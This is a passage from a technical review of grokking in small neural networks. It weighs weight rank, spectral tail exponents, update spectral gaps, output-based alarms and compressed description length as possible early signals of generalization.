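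The ranks of weight matrices separate successful runs from failures more clearly, at least after the transition. In Mehendale and Chopra's 29 successful transformers, the effective rank of the block input matrix fell by an average of 60% after step 4,000, compared with 15 to 23% in seven transformers that memorized without grokking. Comparing runs at the same step removes the effect of training time. At step 12,500, successful runs that had not yet reached their onset needed an average of 72 directions to account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Those past their onset needed 32, and the run with the same weight decay that never grokked needed 86. At step 5,000, the runs that later grokked had averaged 73.5 directions and the one that never did had 75, so the count was almost no help in predicting which would succeed.

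### Layer normalization and the optimizer

Truong tested whether layer normalization affects the timing by adding it to the transformer and changing nothing else. The share of the embedding's compression complete by the onset dropped from 87% to 25%. The effective rank at the onset was about 1.5 times its final value without layer normalization and about 3.2 times with it.

This comparison used few seeds and ended at 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A larger set of longer runs without layer normalization gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. Truong guessed that layer normalization delays compression because it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and set the test criteria in advance. The guess failed the test, because a transformer that rescaled only its embedding output completed 90% of its compression by the onset. The reason layer normalization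 delays compression is still unknown.

The optimizer can produce a late fall in rank on its own. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these studies, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant ε. Once a network fits its data almost perfectly, the gradients can become smaller than ε, and ε then controls the size of the updates. In Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons, the largest singular value roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000 while the weaker half of the directions hardly changed, so the effective rank fell from 114 to 104. When they continued training with an ε a hundred times larger, the effective rank rose slightly instead, and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

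Without weight decay, these perceptrons grokked at about the usual time, and their effective rank later fell by 15%. With ten times the default weight decay, it later fell by only 0.5%, because the decay limited the growth of the strong directions. Yunis's finding that networks need weight decay both to grok and to reach low rank therefore does not extend to these perceptrons, which Mehendale and Chopra trained on squared error.

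Truong found another case of generalization without much compression. When Truong held the norm at exactly its usual onset value, test accuracy on addition levelled off near 99% and the embedding's effective rank stayed near 42 for the full 200,000 steps. With a norm 5% higher, the final effective rank was 12. At the onset, the two networks had similar effective ranks, 46 and 48, which could not have been used to predict which one would compress. Truong excludes the first network from the timing statistics as a boundary case, but it had generalized by the usual 95% rule.

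The stable embedding that AlquBoj and colleagues observed is harder to reconcile with the other results. An embedding can keep directions that the next matrix doesn't use, so the rank of the product can fall while the embedding's rank does not. Their weight decay was weak, at 0.001 to 0.005, and might have left those directions in place. But Truong found that embeddings trained under weaker weight decay ended with lower effective ranks, which suggests the opposite. Truong leaves the disagreement open, and settling it would take runs with the same task, network and training length.

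Other studies have found a rise in rank like the one Fan and colleagues saw at the first surge. Truong cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the dimension of the activations rises briefly as a network begins to generalize on modular division, then falls to a new low. Mehendale and Chopra saw a similar pattern in perceptrons whose first-layer matrix they replaced with a product of two matrices. The product's effective rank fell to 77 near step 330, rose to 106 at the onset near step 1,670, and had fallen to 91 by step 8,000. So even the direction of change at the onset depends on the network, and a rule that uses a fall in rank to detect the onset would have triggered too early in these runs.

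### Directions the outputs depend on

Effective rank describes the weights, which may contain directions that no longer affect the network's outputs. A more direct test is to delete the weakest singular directions of a matrix and measure test accuracy. The usual version finds the fewest directions that preserve 99% of test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra show that this count can fall even when the network still depends on the same number of directions.

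An accuracy-based count of necessary directions can fall even when each direction contributes as much as before, because the count also depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong one. Suppose the correct answer scores 5, its nearest rival scores 4.5, and deleting a direction takes 1 off the correct score. The prediction flips, so the direction counts as necessary. If training later raises the correct score to 8 and the rival stays at 4.5, deleting the same direction still takes off 1 but no longer changes the prediction, so the direction drops out of the count.

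In Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons, the accuracy-based count for the first-layer matrix fell from 110 of 128 directions to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, while the median margin grew more than fourfold. They therefore made a second count, the fewest directions that keep all the output scores within 10% of their original values. This count stayed at about 122, so the network had become more confident without becoming simpler. By step 100,000 the accuracy-based count had climbed back to 89, so even its final value depends on when training stops.

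The transformers did become simpler by this stricter measure. Preserving the outputs took between 27 and 53 directions in each of the four main matrices 3,000 steps before the onset, but only 8 to 13 by the end of training. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. It coincides with the removal of the components the network had used to memorize its training pairs. In the transformers that never grokked, the matrices narrowed slowly and ended two to nine times wider than in those that did.

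For the block input matrix, the output-based count had completed half its fall 862 steps before the onset, while the effective rank fell fastest 905 steps after it. Weight decay may explain much of this difference. Once the outputs no longer depend on a direction, the training loss does little to maintain it, but weight decay in these runs takes about 690 steps to halve a weight, so the direction would remain in the matrix for some time.

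The output-based count needs test inputs but no test labels, so it could be useful where labels are missing. It gives a late warning, because test accuracy was already about 60% when the count had fallen halfway for three of the four matrices. The embedding's count did not fall halfway until about the onset.

### Forcing the rank down, or keeping it up

Timing can't show whether compression helps a network generalize. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether it does by limiting the rank of a matrix W from the start of training. They replaced W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the product's rank can never exceed r.

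This replacement also changes training, because the optimizer updates A and B separately and weight decay acts on each. Together, the two decay terms penalize the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values. A fair comparison therefore needs a control with the same product form but an r large enough not to limit the rank of W.

The perceptron results show why a control is needed. The network normally grokked at about step 12,480. In product form with no effective limit on rank, which was the control, it grokked at step 1,670. With a limit of 32 directions it grokked at step 4,130. The product form therefore produced the entire speed-up, and the limit made the network 2.5 times slower. Without the control, the limited network's threefold speed-up over the normal one could have been mistaken for an effect of low rank.

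In the transformer, the product form slowed grokking. With an ordinary matrix the onset came at step 10,500 on average. The results with a product, for five runs per setting, were:

| Limit on directions | Block input matrix: grokked | Mean onset | Embedding: grokked | Mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
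| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The final solution needs only about 13 directions of the block input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of these limits were high enough to allow it, but 15 of the 20 runs with a limited embedding still failed to grok. A few means were below the control, but they are weak evidence of a speed-up because they exclude every run that had not generalized by step 25,000. The embedding results are also erratic, since a limit of 32 did worse than a stricter limit of 24.

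Mehendale and Chopra also penalized the nuclear norm of the perceptron's first-layer matrix directly. This lowered the matrix's effective rank to 79 by step 11,500, compared with 116 without the penalty, and delayed the onset of grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty three times as strong prevented learning. These results are less informative than the transformer's because the perceptron's solution uses nearly all its directions, so any compression was likely to interfere with it.

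Truong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, interfering with the collapse in entropy by replacing each example's activations at every training step with a blend of 90% its own and 10% those of another example in the batch. The ten networks still grokked, but 5,020 steps later on average (p = 0.044). When they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed its usual course, 28 of 30 networks grokked, with a mean delay of 8,304 steps. They concluded that the collapse in entropy, not the weight norm, is the main driver of generalization in this setting.

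The delay is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Blending unrelated examples multiplies the covariance of the activations by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in every direction, which leaves normalized entropy unchanged. The intervention must therefore work through what the network learns from the blended examples, and blending could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge possible side effects on the gradients and the optimizer, so they prefer to call their evidence "interventional" rather than causal.

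Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their experiments are compatible with the other group's, although the two conclusions seem to contradict each other. One group found that imposing low rank on the weights does not speed up generalization, and the other found that disturbing the activations slows it down. Both results would follow if learning the right features causes both generalization and compression. Disturbing the activations would slow that learning and so delay both, while a rank limit would remove directions without helping the network learn which ones to keep.

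The rank limits applied from the first step, so they also restricted the network's search for a solution. They therefore provide little evidence about the effect of removing surplus directions after memorization. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes a softer penalty to speed up or stabilize the transition. Unlike a fixed limit, the penalty pushes the rank down but lets the training loss maintain or regrow any direction the task needs.

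## Do other features of the singular values give a clearer signal?

Effective rank reduces a matrix's singular values to a single number, so matrices with very different distributions can have the same effective rank. Some researchers have therefore studied the shape of the distribution, especially how far its largest values extend. Others have applied the same mathematics to data other than the weights, such as the training updates or the network's outputs over time.

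### Heavy tails and the exponent alpha

To describe the shape, we square each singular value and divide by N, the length of the matrix's longer side. The results are the eigenvalues of the layer's correlation matrix, together called its spectrum.

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, if a large N × M matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ², nearly all its eigenvalues lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². For a variance of 1, the range is 0.24 to 2.27 for a 784 × 200 matrix and 0 to 4 for a square one. An eigenvalue far above the upper edge shows that the entries are not independent, or that a few of them are far larger than the rest.

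The spectra of trained networks usually have no such sharp edge. The eigenvalues thin out gradually toward the top, with a density roughly proportional to λ^(−α), a pattern known as a heavy tail. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 4, about one in a thousand of the eigenvalues in the tail is more than ten times the value at which the tail begins, compared with one in ten if α is 2. Like effective rank, α does not depend on the overall scale of the weights.

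Fitting α requires choosing where the tail begins. For a starting point λ_min and the n eigenvalues at or above it, the standard estimate is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min). Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Starting the tail at 1 gives α = 1.96, starting it at 2 gives 2.44, and starting it at 4 gives 3.89. WeightWatcher, a program by Charles Martin that computes α, picks the starting point at which the fitted distribution best matches the observed one.

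Martin also helped develop the theory behind the program, heavy-tailed self-regularization. According to this theory, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is still close to random, a layer at 2 is fully trained, and a layer below 2 has overfitted. If that were right, a given α would mean the same thing in any network, unlike a given weight norm.

### Does alpha fall before the onset?

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, followed α in a three-layer perceptron with 200 units in each hidden layer. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps without weight decay, starting from weights eight times the usual size. This is essentially the MNIST setup of Liu and colleagues, with the weaknesses that Chou and colleagues found in it. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, added a one-layer transformer trained on addition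 modulo 113. They report these values of α:

| Network | While memorizing | At peak test accuracy | After a later loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition, average of eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

α fell as both networks generalized. In the transformer it fell in all eight matrices, and the average at peak test accuracy was almost exactly the theoretical ideal. The MNIST network peaked with an average of 2.9, and by the time its average reached 2, its test accuracy was already getting worse.

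Prakash and Martin describe the sharp drop in α as coinciding with the onset of grokking. They give no lead time, and their dates are too rough to calculate one. They place the rapid improvement in test accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in one passage and after step 100,000 in another. Both networks generalized, so the experiments can't provide a false-alarm rate for the onset either. On this evidence, α signals grokking as it begins rather than before it, and waiting for α to reach 2 would delay the signal further.

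They also compared α with the weight norm and three other measures on MNIST. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is below a small threshold. Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| ln|w| over all the weights. The third measures how much the output probabilities change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. Without weight decay, the weight norm kept rising. The other three changed during memorization and grokking, as α did, so the comparison doesn't show that α marks the onset more clearly. Its advantage appears only much later in training.

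### A loss of accuracy long after grokking

Between one million and ten million steps, the MNIST network's test accuracy fell to about 50% while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The transformer's test accuracy also fell, to an average of 68%. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. Both figures are well above chance, which is 10% on MNIST and below 1% on addition, although Prakash and Martin describe the drop as a collapse back to chance.

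On MNIST, α dropped below 2 in both layers around the time the network lost test accuracy. It is unclear which came first. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that the drop directly preceded the loss of accuracy and also that it coincided with it, but in 2026 they mostly placed the drop slightly after the loss. The other measures did not distinguish the loss from what came before. Sparsity kept increasing and the response to deleted weights stayed low. Weight entropy fell sharply, although Golechha had suggested that such a fall was a sign of generalization. With a weight decay of 0.01, the network kept most of its test accuracy and α levelled off near 2.

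On addition, α rose to 3.9 as the transformer lost generalization. This was close to its value of 4.1 during memorization, so α alone was not enough to tell a transformer that had yet to generalize from one that no longer generalized well. An α below 2 is not a reliable sign of overfitting either, since four of the eight matrices were below 2 when test accuracy peaked.

In their 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin rely more on a measure they call correlation traps. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the values, and count the eigenvalues that still lie well beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. A few huge weights can produce such outliers, because a single weight of size a guarantees an eigenvalue of at least a²/N. After the loss, the MNIST network's first layer had a weight of about −14.8, which guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 0.28, compared with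 an edge of about 0.06 for its random starting weights.

Neither network had any traps during memorization or at peak test accuracy, so traps do not predict grokking. After its test accuracy fell, the transformer had an average of about five traps per matrix. The MNIST network with weight decay also developed traps, even though its test accuracy fell only slightly, so their presence does not show how far accuracy will fall.

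### Can one trust a tail fit on a small matrix?

The two MNIST matrices in the table have 200 eigenvalues each, the transformer's matrices have at most 128, and only some of these belong to the tail. If the tail contains 25 eigenvalues, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√25, which is 0.2 at α = 2 and 0.6 at α = 4. The true uncertainty is larger, because this formula assumes we know where the tail begins.

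A fall from 4.1 to 2.0 across eight matrices is too large and too consistent to be a fitting error. But the fits are too uncertain to establish whether a particular matrix is at 2.3 or 2.0, or at which step it crossed 2, and an alarm based on crossing a theoretical threshold needs that precision.

For addition, Prakash and Martin found that the transformer's whole spectrum resembled a power law, not just its upper end, which they say makes the tail very hard to fit reliably. They also warn that α may be unreliable after the loss of accuracy, because the outliers distort the fit.

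Evidence from outside grokking gives little reason to expect a given value of these measures to mean the same thing in every setting. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) trained 44 perceptrons on each of two datasets and computed several WeightWatcher measures. One measure, which combines α with the overall scale of the spectrum, had a correlation with test accuracy of −0.22 on images, which is not statistically different from zero, and 0.44 on tabular data. The study compared finished networks, which is different from following one network through training.

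### The spectral gap of training updates

A weight matrix reflects all of training so far, including the random initial weights. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looks only at recent changes. At each step, Xu records the update (new weights minus old) for the 131,072 weights in a transformer's attention layers. The last 20 updates define a 20 × 20 Gram matrix, whose (i, j) entry is the dot product of updates i and j.

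The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix show how many directions the recent training updates cover. If all 20 updates pointed the same way, only one eigenvalue would be nonzero, and if they were perpendicular and equally long, all 20 eigenvalues would be equal. Xu's spectral gap is the difference between the second-largest eigenvalue and the third.

Xu tracked this gap on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds for each setting:

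| Runs | Weight decay | Gap declined | Mean decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operations, grokked | 1 | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four, did not grok | 0 | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| Two harder operations, did not grok | 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two, did not grok | 0 | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

The gap declined in 12 of 12 grokking runs and 1 of 24 controls. However, 18 of the controls had no weight decay, so they differed from the grokking runs in training as well as in outcome. Only six controls had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, and the gap declined in one of those six, at step 41,700.

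The decline in this table is the gap early in training divided by the gap after grokking, so one can calculate it only once the network has generalized. Xu gives no lead time for these runs and describes the underlying structure as forming during memorization and sharpening at the transition. The result shows that the gap can identify runs that have grokked, but not that it can predict grokking.

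Part of the decline may also come from the updates getting smaller. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix scale with the square of the update size, so if every update became 6.3 times smaller and kept its direction, the gap would shrink about 40-fold. Ruling this out would require a measure of the gap that doesn't depend on update size.

In the study of early-warning signals, Xu measured the same kind of gap on two tasks closer to language. In Dyck, the network reads a string of parentheses and predicts how deeply nested each position is. In SCAN, it turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Across six grokking runs, the gap at the 95% onset was already 4.5 to 50 times smaller than its earlier peak, so some of the decline came before the onset.

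It is still unclear whether this could warn of grokking during training. Xu doesn't date the start of the decline, and the Dyck networks grokked so early that the original checkpoints, 200 steps apart, gave only three to seven updates before the onset. When Xu repeated two of the six runs with more frequent checkpoints, the gap oscillated as it declined, so a warning based on a threshold could come too early. The ratio of the largest singular value to the second-largest, which does not depend on the size of the updates, stayed moderate, at about 2 to 6. Xu's theory predicts dramatic spikes in this ratio only for much larger networks, with around 100 million parameters. For these tasks, Xu instead proposes the commutator defect as an early warning. It measures how much the order of two training batches matters.

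The same study tracks the gap between the two largest singular values of the query matrix, one of the weight matrices in an attention layer. This gap is small at the onset and keeps growing long afterwards. On Dyck, it started at 0.03 and reached up to 1.89 by the end of training, but stayed below 0.15 in networks without weight decay. Xu concludes that weight decay opens the gap after the network has generalized, so the gap is a lagging signature on this task. Xu had found that the gap opened before generalization on modular arithmetic, so its timing depends on the task.

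The weight gap can keep widening while the update gap closes, because the weights are the accumulated result of all training steps so far and the update gap describes only the latest ones.

### An alarm based on the network's outputs

The method of Wang and colleagues doesn't examine the weights at all. It detects periods when the network's outputs stop changing in a regular way, using the following steps:

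1. Choose 100 training examples. Every two training steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each one.
2. Summarize these 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Unlike an average, the quantiles show whether a few examples are behaving differently from the rest.
3. Divide training into windows of 500 steps. In each window, fit a linear model that predicts how the quantiles will change next from several successive readings.
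4. Use the model's main components to reconstruct the whole window from its beginning. The residual is the size of the error relative to the size of the data.
5. Raise an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two successive windows.

For example, if every quantile moved 1% closer to zero at each reading, the linear model would reconstruct the window perfectly and the residual would be zero. A high residual means no simple linear rule describes the change. The method is spectral because its model is built from eigenvalues, but these eigenvalues describe how the outputs change over time. It needs labels only for the training examples, so it could work where test labels are missing.

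The main test used transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Five of them grokked, and 12 had not reached 99% test accuracy when training stopped at step 6,000. Wang and colleagues left out runs with a weight decay of 2 because they generalized too early to count as grokking.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs flagged before onset | Other runs flagged | Median lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
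| Above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The loosest rule flags 16 of the 17 runs. Only 31% of its alarms are correct, barely above the 29% of runs that grok, so its long lead is of little use. Under the two-window rule, 40% of the alarms are correct. These rates are also very uncertain because there are so few runs. The 95% intervals for the two-window rule are 28% to 99.5% for the detection rate, 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate, and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. The lower end of the interval for the lead is shorter than a single window. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came after the onset, and including that run reduces the median lead to 574 steps.

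Wang and colleagues also measured how well the residual ranks grokking runs above the others. It scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a better threshold might exist. However, the thresholds don't seem to carry over to new seeds. The two-window rule raised no alarms on another set of 5 grokking runs and 11 others.

The ranking also depends heavily on the scoring method. Scoring each run by its highest residual gave 0.41, slightly worse than chance, while the weight norm scored 0.98. The norm probably did so well because weight decay varied between runs and affects both the norm and whether a network generalizes within 6,000 steps. Its score may therefore mainly reflect how each network was trained.

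The residual was a better indicator than the norm of when a network would grok. Wang and colleagues set a threshold for each measure that gave false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs in one set, then applied it to another set. The residual crossed its threshold before the onset in three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, and the norm did so in none.

Only the start of the residual's rise can serve as a warning. In runs with a weight decay of 1, the residual peaked on average 675 to 987 steps after the onset, depending on the window length. It peaked higher in runs without weight decay, whose test accuracy averaged only 32.5%.

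The residual appears to reflect real changes in the network. When Wang and colleagues added small random disturbances to the weights, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps changed about three times as much if the residual had been high. But halving the learning rate when the alarm fired did not reliably speed up grokking, and it prevented grokking in one of ten runs.

The alarm also depends on the choice of output. In four grokking runs, the log-probabilities triggered an alarm every time, twice before the onset. The raw answer scores triggered three alarms, all after the onset, and the network's internal activations triggered none. Log-probabilities also gave shorter lead times on modular multiplication than on addition, and the method failed in some other settings, including addition with half the pairs used for training.

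## Does a network become more compressible as it generalizes?

The weight norm, effective rank and tail exponent each measure one way a network can be simple. The size of a compressed network can reflect several of these at once, because small weights, low-rank matrices and repeated patterns all take less space to store. Some researchers have therefore compressed networks throughout training to see whether the file shrinks as the network generalizes.

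### Lookup tables and rules

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a one-line program can print it, but most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. No procedure can compute the exact complexity of every string, but any compressed file gives an upper limit, because the file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original.

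The minimum description length principle applies this idea to learning. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to write down both the model and whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total.

Suppose a network trains on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, which is 2,554 examples. Specifying one answer out of 113 takes 6.8 bits, so listing all the training answers takes about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. A lookup table has to store that whole list, so it doesn't compress the answers. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" fits in under 100 bytes, however many examples there are. If a memorizing network resembles a lookup table and a generalizing one resembles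 a rule, the network's description length should fall during grokking.

### Removing the noise before compressing

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, looked for this drop in transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113. When they compressed the raw weights directly with bzip2, a standard compression program, the file size hardly changed during training, apart from a slight dip in some networks around the time those networks generalized.

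The raw file is mostly noise. Training leaves much of the starting weights' randomness in place, and bzip2 has to preserve every digit of a weight like 0.1372846, even though 0.14 may work just as well. Judging by its dimensions, the one-layer transformer has roughly 225,000 weights, which take up 900 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each. In a file that large and noisy, any change in the few kilobytes needed for the answers would be too small to notice.

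In a blog post of the same title, DeMoss and colleagues compare their solution to JPEG, which discards fine detail that people hardly see in a photograph. They discard detail in the weights that hardly affects the training loss. For each saved copy of the network, the procedure is:

1. Let a search program choose two settings, τ and Δ, for the whole network.
2. Split each weight matrix into its singular directions and keep the strongest ones, just enough for their singular values to make up a share τ of the total. Store these directions in place of the matrix if that takes fewer numbers. For a 128 × 512 matrix, it does so for up to 102 directions.
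3. Round every stored number to the nearest multiple of Δ. With Δ = 0.05, 0.137 becomes 0.15 and 0.012 becomes 0.
4. Compute the training loss of the simplified network, and reject it unless the loss is within ε of the original.
5. Compress an accepted network with bzip2 and record the file size.
6. Give the search program that size, or infinity for a rejected network, and repeat with new settings.

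The size of the smallest accepted file is the estimate of the network's complexity. This procedure needs only the training data, and it compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than the naive approach.

### When does the file shrink?

DeMoss and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication with 20% of the pairs, and two-layer transformers on subtraction and division with 30%. They used six random seeds and set ε to 1. In the regularized networks, which had weight decay and two further penalties on complexity, the compressed size rose until about the time the networks had memorized the training pairs, then fell as they generalized. In the unregularized networks, which never generalized, it rose during memorization and stayed high.

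The peak therefore comes before the onset, while the fall overlaps with the rise in test accuracy. DeMoss and colleagues give no lead time in steps and don't state the accuracy thresholds they used to mark memorization and generalization. The regularized networks generalized at around step 1,000, so the peak can't have come much more than 1,000 steps earlier.

The peak would be a poor warning sign in any case. It can be recognized only after the size has started to fall, and it coincides with memorization, which training accuracy already shows without extra computation. Part of the rise toward the peak also comes from the procedure itself. A network whose weights are all zero gives every answer the same probability, so its loss is ln 113, or about 4.7. An untrained network has a similar loss, so with ε = 1 an almost empty file would pass the test until the training loss drops below about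 3.7. The estimate must then rise as the network fits its data.

The later fall is more informative, because the training loss is already close to zero by then. A monitor could flag grokking during training when the size drops, say, 10% below its highest value so far. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule, so on present evidence the fall only coincides with grokking.

It is also unclear how often the file would shrink without generalization. The unregularized networks are weak negative controls, because regularization makes weights smaller and less detailed, which could shrink the file of a network that never generalizes. Networks trained with the same regularization on random labels, or on too few pairs to generalize, would be better controls.

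Description length also includes the length of the data when encoded using the model. The 2026 paper *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tracked this code length for grammatical phrases while a language model trained on general text. Most of the drop in code length came while the model's grammatical accuracy was rising, even though its overall training loss fell smoothly. A phrase's code length depends only on the probability the model assigns it, and the accuracy test compares the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so we would expect the two measures to improve at about the same time.

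### The tolerance and the compressor

DeMoss and colleagues repeated their measurements with different values of the tolerance ε. A larger tolerance gave smaller files, as expected, but file size still rose and then fell. At the end of training, file size was roughly linear in the logarithm of ε.

A tolerance of 1 still allows the compressed network to be much worse than the original. If the loss rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the typical probability the network assigns to a correct training answer drops from almost 100% to 37%. Describing 2,554 answers then takes up to 460 more bytes, which is worthwhile only if the network's file shrinks by more than that. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n for n examples. This suggests a value far below 1 here, although the result applies to large n and does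 not give the constant of proportionality.

With a fixed tolerance, a network may also become more compressible just by becoming more confident. If the 112 wrong answers all have the same score, the loss stays below 1 as long as the correct answer leads by a margin of at least 4.2. A network with a margin of 10 can therefore lose 58% of it to rounding, while one with a margin of 20 can lose 79% and so can use coarser rounding relative to its weights. Mehendale and Chopra found a similar problem when they judged compressed matrices by test accuracy, and this effect could explain some of the shrinkage here.

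Whether complexity appears to rise and fall can depend on the compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights and skipped the singular directions, the compressed files were about twice as large. The rise and fall was still visible in networks trained with all their penalties, but not in those trained on addition or subtraction with weight decay alone. Weight decay alone is the usual setup for grokking, so someone using the simpler compressor might have concluded that complexity has little to do with grokking.

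Rounding works better in some other networks. Urdshals and colleagues compressed the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They compared the results with the local learning coefficient, a complexity measure based on the shape of the loss around a network's weights. The relationship between compressibility and the coefficient was particularly close for rounding, and linear over much of training. They did not study grokking, but their result gives some independent support to file size as a measure of complexity.

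In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a very different compressor. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by value, replaced each weight with its group number, and cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks. A precomputed table gives the complexity of each block, based on how often small, randomly chosen programs produce it. A block that appears n times adds its own complexity plus log₂ n to the total, so 16 copies add only 4 bits more than one.

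In a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, this complexity stayed high until step 1,000 and dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the groups, so a uniform shrinking of the weights cannot explain the drop. But the study identifies the stages of training from four checkpoints, each ten times later than the previous one, so it can't show whether the drop came before the onset. The measure also depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons. Reordering them can change the blocks without changing the network's outputs.

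Some networks seem to generalize without becoming compressible in this sense. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers on three arithmetic operations at once, then kept only the 64 strongest directions of each weight matrix's change during training. In the smallest network, where the matrices have up to 128 directions, this cut accuracy from about 99% to 67% with the weakest weight decay and to 3.5% with the strongest. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that deleting small weights or rescaling the weights by 5% also made such networks fail, which suggests that they would tolerate little rounding.

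These results seem hard to reconcile with Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which needed only 8 to 13 directions per matrix. One likely reason is that Xu compressed the change in the weights instead of the final weights. Weight decay had almost erased the random starting weights by the end of training, so the change includes their negative, which uses every direction. Dropping the change's weaker directions leaves part of the starting weights in the rebuilt network. Stronger decay also makes the final weights smaller, so this leftover noise does more damage, which fits the pattern in Xu's results. Compressing the final weights directly would show how much of the difference remains.

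Xu recovered 93 to 99% of the original accuracy using only five main directions of the path the weights took during training. Each direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights, so storing five of them takes more space than storing the weights. The directions give a short description of the network only for someone who already has the training run.

It is hard to claim that these measures capture Kolmogorov complexity, because a training run can have a short description. If training is deterministic, the training program, random seed, training answers and number of steps are enough to reproduce the weights exactly. For these tasks, that description could take just a few kilobytes at any point in the run, and only the step number would change. The rise and fall in measured complexity is therefore a property of compressors that work on the weights alone, and the true Kolmogorov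 complexity of the weights may hardly change.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses the training run in a more practical way. It starts with the prequential code, which encodes each new example using a model trained on the earlier ones, so the sender doesn't have to send the weights. The paper proves that the excess cost of this code, called the prequential regret, limits the complexity of the trained network. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have description-length measures with optimality guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. Both papers address the lack of an agreed way to count the bits in a trained network.

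### How small would a network have to be?

DeMoss and colleagues also used the compressed size to calculate a limit on the error on unseen examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the network's complexity and n is the number of training examples. A small network that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck, so it should also do well on new ones.

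The limit is useful only if it is below 100%. Assuming no training errors, natural logarithms and δ = 0.05, and counting K in bits, the largest compressed network that would meet each limit is:

| Limit on test error | 2,554 examples | 3,831 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100% | 636 bytes | 955 bytes |
| 50% | 157 bytes | 237 bytes |
| 10% | 5 bytes | 8 bytes |

The printed formula omits the conversion from bits to natural units. Including it would raise the first limit from 636 to about 917 bytes. If the one-layer transformer's 900 kilobytes compress by a factor of 30 to 40, the result is 22 to 30 kilobytes, which is still at least 24 times too large for the bound to rule out even a 100% error rate.

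None of the networks was small enough to give a meaningful limit, although those trained with the full set of penalties came closest. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets and the large number of weights. By the same rough estimate, the compressed network is about ten times larger than a plain list of the training answers. Its size may still be a useful relative measure of complexity, but the network does not yet compress its data well in the sense of minimum description length.

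### Training a network to be compressible

DeMoss and colleagues use a regularizer that combines three penalties. They reason that a weight between 0 and λ, known to a precision of δ, can hold log₂(λ/δ) bits. With a range of 1 and a precision of 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. Halving the range or doubling δ reduces this by one bit.

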